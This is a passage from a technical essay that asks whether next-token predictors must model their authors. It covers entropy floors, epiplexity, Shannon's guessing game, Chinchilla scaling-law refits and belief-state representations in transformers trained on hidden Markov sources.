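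The model can't copy the author's method, because it only supplies probabilities. A random draw outside the model picks each digit of m, so when m is complete the model has no primes in reserve. (Cao and Vempala's theorem about recurrent tests avoids the difficulty by allowing the network enough running time to factor by brute force.)

### Hashes, results, errors and "mongo"

A hash function turns any string into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. It is easy to run and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose a web page gives the hash of 30 random letters and then the letters themselves. Almost certainly no other string of 30 letters has that hash, so the entropy floor for the letters is practically zero. But a predictor that can't reverse the hash has a loss of 4.7 bits per letter, or 141 bits in all. If the page gave the letters first, the predictor could easily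 compute the hash from them.

The difficulty comes from the order of the text, not from a general difference between predicting and writing. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that continuing a given text convincingly is even harder than assigning probabilities to its next token. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, added that ordinary texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. For example, a record of a chess game may name the winner before listing the moves, so a good enough predictor has to work out what winning play looks like.

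Knowing the author's habits would not help predict the factors or the letters, because the predictor lacks a way to run a function backwards. The author, which may well be a short script, could not do this either.

In a results section, the missing information is about the world, because scientists are reporting instrument readings that the reader hasn't seen. Some of the result may follow from the methods and the laws of nature, and some is measurement noise that no computation could predict. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* passes on a similar example from Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a new disease they don't understand. A doctor records, for instance, that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A system that predicted many such histories well would have to form some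 theory of the disease, but it would need to know very little about the doctor. The example therefore supports Sutskever's claim about representing the process behind a text, but the process here is mostly not a person.

Predicting human errors can involve modeling the author. Yudkowsky notes that a model trained on people's mistakes learns to predict them, which takes a different skill from making them. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher who posted a critique the next day, divides errors into systematic and random ones. He thinks the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that led to it. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will write 52 − 38 = 26, and a predictor that follows the same faulty procedure will correctly predict the child's next answer. This is one of the better cases for author simulation, although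 the predictor simulates only one small procedure. Kulveit says random errors are more like lottery numbers.

Yudkowsky's last example is a person who, asked to make up random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that has read the speaker's entire social media history and gives "mongo" a 20% probability of coming next. He adds that he isn't saying GPTs are at this level. At 20%, the loss on the word is 2.3 bits. If "mongo" looked like one of a million equally likely inventions, the loss would be 20 bits, so the imagined mind does better by nearly 18 bits. This assumes that the speaker's history contains some trace of why "mongo" would come to mind. If it doesn't, those bits belong to the entropy floor, and even a mind of unlimited power couldn't avoid losing them.

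He describes the task as modelling what the speaker was thinking, which requires at least a model of an agent. However, he does not expect the predictor to do this by simulating the author, just as someone predicting how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't do it by behaving like flint. He guesses that most of the work would be inferring exactly who is talking, and that this is harder than being that person and saying "mongo".

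### Structure and noise for a limited predictor

The factors of a 600-digit product are fully determined, but a feasible predictor can't distinguish their first digits from noise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give definitions of structure and randomness that take this into account. Let X be a whole dataset and T a limit on running time. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to possible datasets within time T, choose the P* that minimises

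|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. Then

- **epiplexity** is |P*|, the length of the best program, and measures the structure that a predictor with this time limit can extract;
- **time-bounded entropy** is E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the randomness that remains for such a predictor.

Time-bounded entropy per token is close to the practical floor. It can be slightly higher because any addition to the program must save at least as many bits of data as it contains, whereas Dalla Riva's penalty on complexity could take any value. In 10,000 detective novels with six equally likely suspects each, a perfect solver would save about 26,000 bits, or about three kilobytes. A program for solving mysteries would have to be shorter than that to be worth including, unless it also helped with other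 text. As the dataset grows, longer programs become worthwhile.

The definitions give sensible answers for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. If a generator turns 256 random bits into a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for predictors limited to polynomial time, the output has nearly maximal entropy, about a million bits, and almost no epiplexity. The lowest loss these predictors can reach is therefore far above the Shannon entropy, even though the output contains almost no structure they could learn.

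This weakens any inference from a large gap to a strong pressure to learn. It also affects the second step of the objection, because Finzi and colleagues found a flat loss curve on text with no randomness in it. They trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of zeros and ones that change step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The model was given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row completely determines the answer, so the entropy floor is zero for every rule. Under rule 15, which gives periodic patterns, the model soon predicted almost perfectly. Under rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, its loss fell slowly and epiplexity was high. Under rule 30, which gives chaotic patterns, its loss made no progress, so nobody could tell the rule from coin flips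 by the loss curve alone.

Order also matters to a computationally limited predictor. Finzi and colleagues use functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert to prove that the same data can have higher time-bounded entropy in one order than in the other, even though the Shannon entropy is the same in both. In an experiment with eight steps of rule 30, the loss of a model predicting forwards reached the Shannon entropy, while the loss of a model predicting backwards stayed above it. A model can also learn more from the harder order. Models trained on chess games with the final position before the moves had higher loss than models trained on the usual order, but also higher epiplexity. They later did better at judging which side was ahead, and about equally well at chess puzzles.

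Two further experiments support Yudkowsky more directly, because the models learned to do something that the program generating their data never did. In the first, the program applied four steps of rule 30 to a row of 32 cells, but the model was given the starting row with h cells missing. It had to infer the missing cells from the result as the result appeared. Its loss fell to h bits, as expected if it inferred everything that could be inferred. The training computation needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model tried every possible combination of values for the missing cells.

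The second experiment used sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol's probability depended on the one before. The model saw some of these probabilities in advance and had to estimate the others from the sequence itself. It learned first to use the ones it saw and later to estimate the rest, and its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both. The generating program had no need to estimate anything, since it had all the probabilities. (Work on hidden Markov sources has a sharper version of this, in which predicting a source can take more states than generating it.)

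Finzi and colleagues compare this to a detective novel. The author may have chosen the murderer first and then arranged the clues, without deducing anything from them. A predictor that solves the mystery is therefore doing something the author may not have done, which counts against the idea that it succeeds by simulating the author.

Limited computation can favour something closer to an agent model. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel across the row and collide in regular ways. Finzi and colleagues trained one model to predict the final row directly and another to write out the intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct model did better, probably by learning about the travelling patterns and their collisions. Above a certain amount of computation, the model that worked through the steps suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped because the rule is short. Beliefs and goals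 might relate to a writer's brain roughly as those patterns relate to the cells. A predictor without enough computation to simulate the brain could then predict better by representing the beliefs and goals instead. The analogy is only suggestive, because nobody has measured how much computation such a representation would avoid.

### What the critics accepted

Yudkowsky drew a bolder conclusion from his examples, calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs train on is harder than being an actual human. He added that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

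Kulveit agrees that learning to predict text need not stop at human ability, but he rejects this comparison. Brains predict their own sensory input, and doing that perfectly is also a task without an upper limit. Astral Codex Ten draws the same parallel between predicting the next token and the next sense-datum. For Kulveit, people and GPTs differ in what data they predict, how they are built and what limits they work under. Both have to allocate limited computation, a problem of what he calls "cognitive economy". We therefore can't infer much about what a system will learn from what its loss function would ideally reward. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but we learn almost nothing about human minds from that fact. He thinks a predictor with limited resources would likewise use very little of them to model a list of random words in detail.

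Christiano illustrates the problem with a variant of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the time takes no skill.

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said he was answering the argument that AIs trained to imitate human text have no reason to learn abilities that humans lack. He agreed that GPT's task is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if both are solved perfectly. Another commenter interpreted his claim as saying that GPT's task is harder than being a human only as well as actual humans do it, and Yudkowsky confirmed this. The same commenter noted that this is true of practically any task, including chess and computing digits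 of pi. Replying to Kulveit, a defender of the post argued that Yudkowsky was only describing the slope of the loss at about human ability, where further improvement still lowers it.

A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* found two motte-and-baileys in the post, arguments that advance a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. In the first, the bold claim is that GPTs are predictors and not imitators or simulators, and the modest one is the fact that their training task is prediction. In the second, the bold claim is that this task is harder than the task of being human, and the modest one is that being human isn't enough to solve it. The reviewer preferred an earlier post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, which reaches the modest conclusion without making the bold claims.

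Yudkowsky is right on the reading he affirmed, because the training objective keeps rewarding skill beyond the author's. The experiments with missing cells and missing probabilities show that training can sometimes produce that skill. But the experiment with rule 30 over 48 steps shows that a possible reward may have no effect on what a model learns. His further conclusion, that GPTs would not think as humans do, doesn't follow from the difficulty of the task.

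Christiano raises the open question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. He suggests comparing how well a model predicts the outcome of a news story directly with how well it does so by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story. To the extent that the second works better, the model has learned to copy useful steps of human thought, which is a form of author simulation in the text itself. Christiano expects this to remain an empirical question until models are far more capable.

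### How well people predict text

Being able to write text does not make people good at predicting it. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested this with two online games, using passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In the first, 60 people guessed the most likely next token, saw the right answer, and went on to the next, making 18,530 guesses in total. They were right 29% of the time. On the same data GPT-3, then one of the strongest models, was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, a small model even then, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

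Accuracy leaves out most of what log loss measures, so the second game estimated people's loss. In it, 54 participants saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one from the smallest GPT-2 model, and rated how likely each was to be the real one, choosing among eleven probabilities from 1% to 99%. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated the loss people would have had if they had given probabilities for the whole vocabulary. This loss was higher than the small GPT-2 models' loss. The estimate is less reliable than the accuracy figures because some players found the scoring hard to understand, and because people who are bad at stating probabilities will do badly in this game however well they understand the text.

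People nevertheless wrote more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to consider all the plausible ones and use features of the text that don't affect its coherence. So human ability doesn't limit how well a model can predict text, even on ordinary web pages that involve no cryptography.

The result also supports the objection. The participants presumably understood other people's beliefs and aims much better than a network with 125 million parameters did, and they still lost. A good understanding of authors is therefore not enough for low loss, and the small models probably got most of their advantage in simpler ways. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that one is the general knowledge language models can store. Unfamiliar tokens may also have handicapped the participants,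 because the gap in accuracy shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens. Neither game separately scored the places where knowing what a writer wants should matter most, such as the culprit's name at the end of a detective story.

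## Estimating the floor: Shannon's guessing game and the Chinchilla fit

The games in which small language models beat people measured how well people predict text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, devised much the same game in 1951, but he used people's guesses to estimate how predictable English itself is. Such estimates matter to the objection because we can't tell how much excess loss a trained model has without some idea of the entropy floor.

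### Guesses and bets

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon had a reader guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space. The reader kept guessing each character until right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses it took. In one passage of 102 characters, the reader guessed 79 on the first try and 8 on the second.

The list of guess counts holds the same information as the passage. Imagine a twin of the reader who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given a count of 3, the twin would skip the first two guesses and write down the third, and could recover the whole passage this way. The entropy of the passage therefore can't exceed the entropy of the counts. If qᵢ is the share of characters that took i guesses, Shannon's bounds are

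Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy per character ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

If a reader needs one guess for 80% of characters, two for 10%, three for 5% and four for 5%, Shannon's bounds on the entropy are 0.5 and 1.02 bits per character. His own data, with about 100 characters of context, gave bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits. If all 27 characters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.75 bits.

The lower bound holds only for an ideal reader, who always guesses in order of true probability. Suppose a text is completely determined, but the reader always hesitates between two characters and needs a second guess half the time. Both formulas then give 1 bit, although the entropy is zero. Human readers are not ideal, so only the 1.3 figure is a bound on the entropy of English.

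Guess counts also discard information, because a reader who is certain of the next letter and one who only slightly prefers it are both counted as right on the first guess. Thomas Cover and Roger King's *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978) addressed this by having people bet. Before each character, the player divides all their capital among the 27 possibilities, and the house pays 27 for 1 on the right one. Betting a share b on that character multiplies the capital by 27b. The shares are in effect probabilities, so the capital's average growth, in doublings per character, is log₂ 27 minus the player's log loss. Cover and King estimated the entropy at about 1.3 bits per character, which corresponds to about three and a half doublings per character.

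Apart from sampling error, a player's log loss is an upper bound on the entropy, as is a language model's log loss on fresh text. A better predictor can only lower that bound. Establishing a lower bound would require showing that no predictor could do better, but even completely determined text can look random to every feasible predictor, as products of large primes show.

### Ten thousand characters of context

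Shannon thought the entropy per character levelled off around 100 characters of context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek tested this with four open language models. At 100 characters, the models' losses on web pages were within Shannon's bounds, but they kept falling slowly up to the longest contexts tested, about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. The fourth, which the researchers had trained themselves on far less text, behaved similarly.

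The trend is consistent with an old conjecture by Wolfgang Hilberg that the entropy per character shrinks towards zero as the context grows, although the decline is much slower than shorter texts had suggested. Poems, however, had higher losses than web pages or Wikipedia, and their curve seemed to flatten. The researchers also counted pairs of characters without using a model, and found small but significant correlations between characters thousands of places apart.

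The coin-flippers Anna and Ben suggest one explanation: something such as the author or topic stays fixed throughout a text, and the reader gradually identifies it. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek consider the general case of a hidden variable shared by the whole text. The loss should then level off at whatever randomness remains once the reader knows the variable. They saw no plateau in some kinds of text, so they conclude that this remaining randomness would have to be less than half a bit per character. The alternative is that distant parts of a text depend on each other directly, as when a character in a novel keeps a promise made three chapters earlier. Information about the author could help prediction under either explanation, but neither requires it.

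In the model they trained themselves, loss at short contexts leveled off quickly, while loss at long contexts fell much more slowly. A training curve that averages over all positions can therefore look nearly flat while the model is still learning to use distant text.

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) asked where the entropy comes from. They had a language model divide each of 925 Reddit stories into at most four coherent parts, then divide each part again, down to single tokens, producing a tree with the story's main idea at the top and its words at the bottom. The sizes of the parts resembled those in a random model that places three dividers at random among the tokens and repeats this within each part. They calculated that the random trees have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had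 a loss of 2.56 nats per token on the same stories, or roughly Shannon's 1 bit per character.

The two numbers also rose together across four kinds of text. Children's stories had the lowest values and modern poetry had the highest. The poetry divided best into about six parts at a time. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a text's hierarchy of meaning contributes substantially to its entropy.

If the text determines its tree, the entropy of the text equals the entropy of the tree plus the uncertainty about the words that remains once the tree is known. With 2.5 nats for the tree and at most 2.56 for the text, no more than 0.06 nats per token would be left for choosing the words. That seems too little, because the tree records only where the divisions fall, and the same tree fits a story about a wedding and one about a shipwreck. Presumably the divisions in real stories are much more predictable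 than in the random model, even though the sizes of the parts are similar on average. Zhong and colleagues warn that the entropy is sensitive to how the smallest parts divide, and that their theory leaves out word choice, syntax and knowledge of the world. So we can't tell from their study what share of the entropy comes from meaning, let alone from anything about authors.

### Splitting Chinchilla's loss

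Scaling laws offer another route to the floor. Instead of taking the best predictor's loss as an upper bound, researchers train many models of different sizes and extrapolate to a model with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and proposed the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. E is what remains when N and D are infinite, and Hoffmann and colleagues write that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". In the terms used here, E is a fitted floor.

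They used their results to choose the size of a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With those numbers, the formula splits Chinchilla's predicted loss into a floor and a reducible part.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the published constants were wrong. Without the original data, they reconstructed 245 of the training runs from a scatter plot in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They then fitted the formula to all but five outliers. The published constants fitted these points badly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents and because their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit. It stopped early because they had averaged the errors instead of summing them. The early stop also explains why the published confidence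 intervals were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

| Nats per token, for Chinchilla | Published constants, rounded | Published constants, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted floor, E | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
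| Reducible loss (last two rows, before rounding) | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The middle column uses A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. The last column uses A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

The two sets of unrounded constants give total losses within about 0.05 nats, but their floors differ by 0.124. This gap is more than half of the reducible loss in the middle column and about four fifths in the last. A fit can describe similar data with either a low floor that loss approaches slowly or a higher floor that it approaches faster, and the refit moved from the first towards the second. Nearly all of the change is in the loss from limited training, which fell by about half.

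The whole 0.124 shouldn't count as uncertainty, because one of the fits contained a mistake. The refit has a standard error of 0.03 on E, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.06. But that standard error is valid only if the formula is right and the fitting program has found the best constants.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how much the second assumption can matter. They applied the usual fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training run, the estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of the difference comes from imperfect optimisation, since the usual procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the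 lowest possible. But on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei don't report a range for E itself, so we can't put an exact figure on the uncertainty in Chinchilla's floor, though it is probably larger than the standard error suggests.

According to the refit, halving both reducible terms would require about 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as many tokens, or about 49 times the computation. This would lower the loss by less than 0.08 nats per token. This is the levelling-off in the second step of the objection, and it would look much the same whether the remaining gains were trivial or important.

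### What a fitted floor absorbs

Even a perfect fit to the training runs would not show that E is the entropy of text, because E also absorbs any part of the loss that shrinks too slowly to detect across the models tested. Suppose part of the loss is proportional to N^−0.02. Making the model ten times larger reduces that part by less than 5%, so a fit to a few hundred runs would probably assign most of it to E, even though it approaches zero as N grows. If models learned some aspect of authors this slowly, its contribution to the loss would look irreducible.

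*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, fits a scaling law with a constant of this kind to the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to reconstruct another network's activations from a small number of features chosen from a large dictionary. Adding the constant, an irreducible error term, improved the fits substantially, though the researchers write that it was not initially clear to them that there should be one. They suggest that the activations may contain some unstructured noise, which is so much harder to model that its exponent would be close to zero.

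Their "irreducible" term also depends on a design choice, the number of features the autoencoder can use at a time. In their fitted formula, the term falls from about 20% of the baseline error with 32 features to 18% with 128. Reconstruction error isn't log loss, so this isn't direct evidence about language. But it shows that a scaling law can require a constant that depends on more than the data.

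For language models, the training recipe can have the same effect. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the training data at 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation. With standard methods, the best loss was about 3.75 nats per token, and larger models eventually did worse because they overfitted. With much stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards a fitted asymptote of 3.43. The researchers also trained 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their outputs. Three of these together beat 3.43, the supposed limit for a single model of infinite size. Increasing both the number of models and their size gave an asymptote of 3.17.

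The figure of 3.43 is a practical floor for one recipe on a small amount of data, and Kim and colleagues present it that way, though someone with only the first scaling curve might have called it irreducible. They also repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated to unlimited data. The three main recipes then agreed much more closely, with asymptotes between 1.89 and 1.96. If every recipe became an ideal predictor in the limit, all the asymptotes would equal the entropy of the text, so this agreement is some evidence of a common floor. However, it comes from fitting curves to the asymptotes of other fitted curves, over an eightfold range of data.

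The floor also varies with the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the Chinchilla formula, with its two exponents forced to be equal, to runs on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The floor was about 1.87, compared with 1.69 and 1.82 for Hoffmann and colleagues' main data. Both the data and the form of the equation changed, so we can't say how much of the difference is due to each.

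Losses per token are also hard to compare because tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, produce tokens of different lengths. The refitted floor of 1.817 nats is 2.62 bits per token, which would be 0.66 bits per character if tokens averaged four characters, or 0.52 if they averaged five. The floor is also an extrapolation: it is the loss the Chinchilla formula predicts as model size and data grow without limit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula closely matched the runs it was fitted to, but predicted the losses of larger models less accurately the more their computation exceeded that of those runs.

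It would help to have a theory that predicts the shape of the curve instead of fitting it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for training data from two properties of the text:

1. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens in proportion to n^−β. (This β is not Chinchilla's.)
2. With P training tokens, sampling noise in the correlations is about 1/√P, so a model can detect dependencies only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
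3. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit in proportion to n^−γ as the context n grows.
4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, its excess loss is therefore proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions used no adjustable constants and were consistent with the learning curves of models they trained from scratch.

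On this account, more data lowers the loss mainly by letting a model use more distant text. That fits the slow improvement at long contexts that Scheibner, Smith and Bialek saw. It also suggests that the remaining reducible loss may depend heavily on long-range facts, such as an opinion the writer stated two pages earlier. But Cagnetta and colleagues' largest models had an effective reach of only a few tens of tokens, so their tests cover a few sentences, not pages. The theory also doesn't locate the floor. Their formula includes a limiting entropy, but they didn't subtract it from the loss when they fitted a plain power law to estimate γ. Over such a short range, a curve approaching a floor can look very much like one approaching zero.

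### The last fractions of a bit

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after OpenAI announced GPT-3, contains the best-known argument that these small remaining gains matter most. He describes what a model learns as its loss falls. An untrained predictor needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense, and each further improvement is smaller and takes longer.

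His example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice if the sentence said "he" instead. But a model that picks the pronoun at random loses only one bit, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Forgetting ten sentences later whether someone is alive or dead adds far less to the loss, under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character by his estimate. He argues that as the easy patterns run out, the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that only reasoning could fix. They include a failure of "theory of mind" in a scene where a dozen people at dinner are scheming for power. Predicting that scene well would take an agent model, so his argument directly challenges the third step of the objection.

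The arithmetic supports him on one point, which is that we can't infer from a small excess loss that a model has little left to learn about people. The refit's reducible loss for Chinchilla is 0.157 nats per token, or about 0.23 bits, more than 8,000 times the reduction from solving the detective novel. At four characters per token, that leaves room for over 500 separate kinds of mistake that each add a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

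His discussion of GPT-3 also understates his case. He wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits per token and the second comes from a formula in nats. GPT-2's 3.3 bits are about 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by only about a quarter. If the lower loss produced the new abilities he saw in GPT-3, it did so with a smaller reduction than he thought.

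The excess loss is large enough to include such mistakes, but that doesn't show it consists of them. Removing the last bits of loss also requires learning many rare facts, such as the middle names of minor officials, which takes memory but no insight. Branwen had long found the argument "logically impeccable" but unconvincing, because a model might spend all its capacity on facts and never learn the harder patterns, or might need more text than exists. GPT-3's abilities changed his mind. They are good evidence that lower loss brought some deeper abilities, but not that the deepest ones come last.

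Branwen's benchmark for human performance is weaker. He put it at about 0.7 bits per character and attributed the gap of more than 0.4 bits between people and models to everything that the model misses. When a reader asked where the 0.7 came from, he said he had rounded it himself from published estimates, including the 0.6 at the bottom of Shannon's range, another researcher's theoretical limit of 0.8, and various upper bounds as low as 1.3. He rounded down because he expected such studies to underestimate people.

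That procedure treats estimates of the entropy of English as measurements of human skill. No reader achieved Shannon's 0.6, and Cover and King's players, who did have a log loss, managed only about 1.3. In the later games on web text, people's estimated loss was higher than even a small GPT-2's. Models may therefore have been better than people at prediction, the reverse of the gap Branwen wanted to explain, even if people understood the dinner party far better than any model of the time.

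Models have since scored below 0.7. Badger and Neligeorge cite DeepSeek's figures of 0.55 bits per byte for its own model V3 and 0.54 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both on excerpts from the Pile, a large public text collection. A byte is about one character in English. The excerpts differ from the texts used for the human estimates, and the models may have seen some of the excerpts in training, so these scores don't prove that the models predict better than people. But 0.7 can hardly be the point at which a predictor understands everything.

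The argument requires figures like DeepSeek's comparison, which scores both models on the same text in bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. But both models are from 2024. It is unclear whether any developer publishes a comparable score for its current base models, and without one outsiders can't tell how much further the loss has fallen.

### How much text gives a model away

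Another way to judge whether an excess loss is small is to ask how soon it would show. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI proposed this in *The Direct Approach* (2023). Imagine an ideal judge who knows both the true probabilities of human text and the model's probabilities. The judge reads a passage by a person and compares how likely it is under each. On average, every token adds the model's excess loss, in nats, to the log-odds that a person wrote the passage. Starting from even odds, the judge reaches 10 to 1 after about

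ln 10 / excess loss per token

tokens. For Chinchilla, that is about 15 tokens with the refit's 0.157 nats and 10 tokens with the unrounded 0.227.

No human reader could be that confident after a dozen words. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. The slowdown also matters for Branwen's argument, because readers would quickly notice the excess loss if it consisted mostly of mistakes like giving Janelle the wrong pronoun. Much of it probably comes from errors readers don't notice, such as slightly wrong probabilities for two synonyms, or errors about facts they don't know. Alternatively, the fitted floor may be too low, in which case the true excess is smaller and even an ideal judge would need more text.

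Suppose we want a model that the ideal judge could identify with odds of only 10 to 1 after 1,000 tokens. Its excess loss would have to be about 0.0023 nats per token. If both reducible terms shrink by the same factor, reaching that loss would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ times Chinchilla's training computation under the refit, and about 8 × 10¹² times under the unrounded published constants. The two fits differ by 0.124 nats in the floor and also in their exponents, and together these differences change the estimate by a factor of about 400.

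Both calculations use text written by people. When a model writes at length, it has to continue its own text, and its errors can build up. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), Steven Cao, Gregory Valiant and Percy Liang compare a model's log loss on human text with the entropy of its predictions as it generates text. The two would match if the model wrote exactly as people do. In practice, the entropy rises and the quality falls as the generated text grows longer. Across models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the mismatch hardly shrank with size, even though larger models have lower loss.

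The usual remedy is to stop the model from choosing unlikely tokens, which makes the text more coherent but less varied and raises the log loss. Cao, Valiant and Liang prove that a model could in principle lower its entropy without raising its loss if it could predict how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each possible next token.

On human text, by contrast, the average entropy of the predictions was close to the average loss at long contexts for three of the four models that Scheibner, Smith and Bialek tested. Each new sentence a person writes gives the model more evidence of what the writer believes and wants, which it can use to correct its predictions. When the model generates text, its only evidence is what it has already written. A model may therefore follow a human author's opinions quite well as it reads, yet fail to keep an invented author's opinions consistent over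 several pages.

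## Transformers trained on hidden Markov sources

Researchers who build the source themselves don't have to estimate the entropy floor, and they know which hidden facts a perfect predictor would track. They write a small random program, train a network on its output, calculate the best possible predictions and compare them with what they find inside the network.

The programs are usually hidden Markov models. Such a model is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A reader sees the tokens but not the states.

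### Three updates by hand

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a source called Zero-One-Random. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are S₀ (about to emit the 0), S₁ (about to emit the 1) and S_R (about to emit the random bit).

A reader who knows this rule still has to find out where in the cycle the source is. The reader's belief state, η, lists the probability of each hidden state. When a token x arrives, the new belief state is

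η′ = ηT(x) / ηT(x)**1**

T(x) is a matrix that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that a source in the first state emits x and moves to the second. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reader starts with no idea of the position, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the tokens are 1, 0, 0.

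1. The first token is 1. S₀ can't emit it. S₁ always does and moves to S_R, which contributes 1/3. S_R does so half the time and moves to S₀, which contributes 1/6. The total is 1/2, so the new belief state is (1/3, 0, 2/3).
2. The second token is 0. S₀ always emits it and moves to S₁, contributing 1/3. S_R emits it half the time and moves to S₀, also contributing 1/3. The new belief state is (1/2, 1/2, 0).
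3. The third token is 0. Of the two remaining states only S₀ can emit it, so the source must now be in S₁, and the belief state is (0, 1, 0).

From here on the reader always knows the position. Three tokens are enough whatever they are.

| Token | Average loss of an ideal reader (bits) |
|---|---|
| First | 1 |
| Second | 0.918 |
| Third | 0.667 |
| Each later token | 0.333 |

Even when the ideal reader has nothing left to learn about the source, its loss averages a third of a bit per token, because one token in three is random. A predictor that ignores the hidden state loses a full bit on every token. The ideal reader's extra loss on the first three tokens adds up to 1.585 bits, or log₂ 3, which equals the initial uncertainty about the position. The losses on the two coin-flippers' texts break down the same way, with uncertainty about the author in place of uncertainty about the position.

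### A fractal inside a network

The main experiment used a source called Mess3, with three hidden states and three letters. At each step the source stays in its state with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. It then emits the letter that belongs to its new state 85% of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. No run of letters identifies the source's state with certainty, so the belief state keeps changing.

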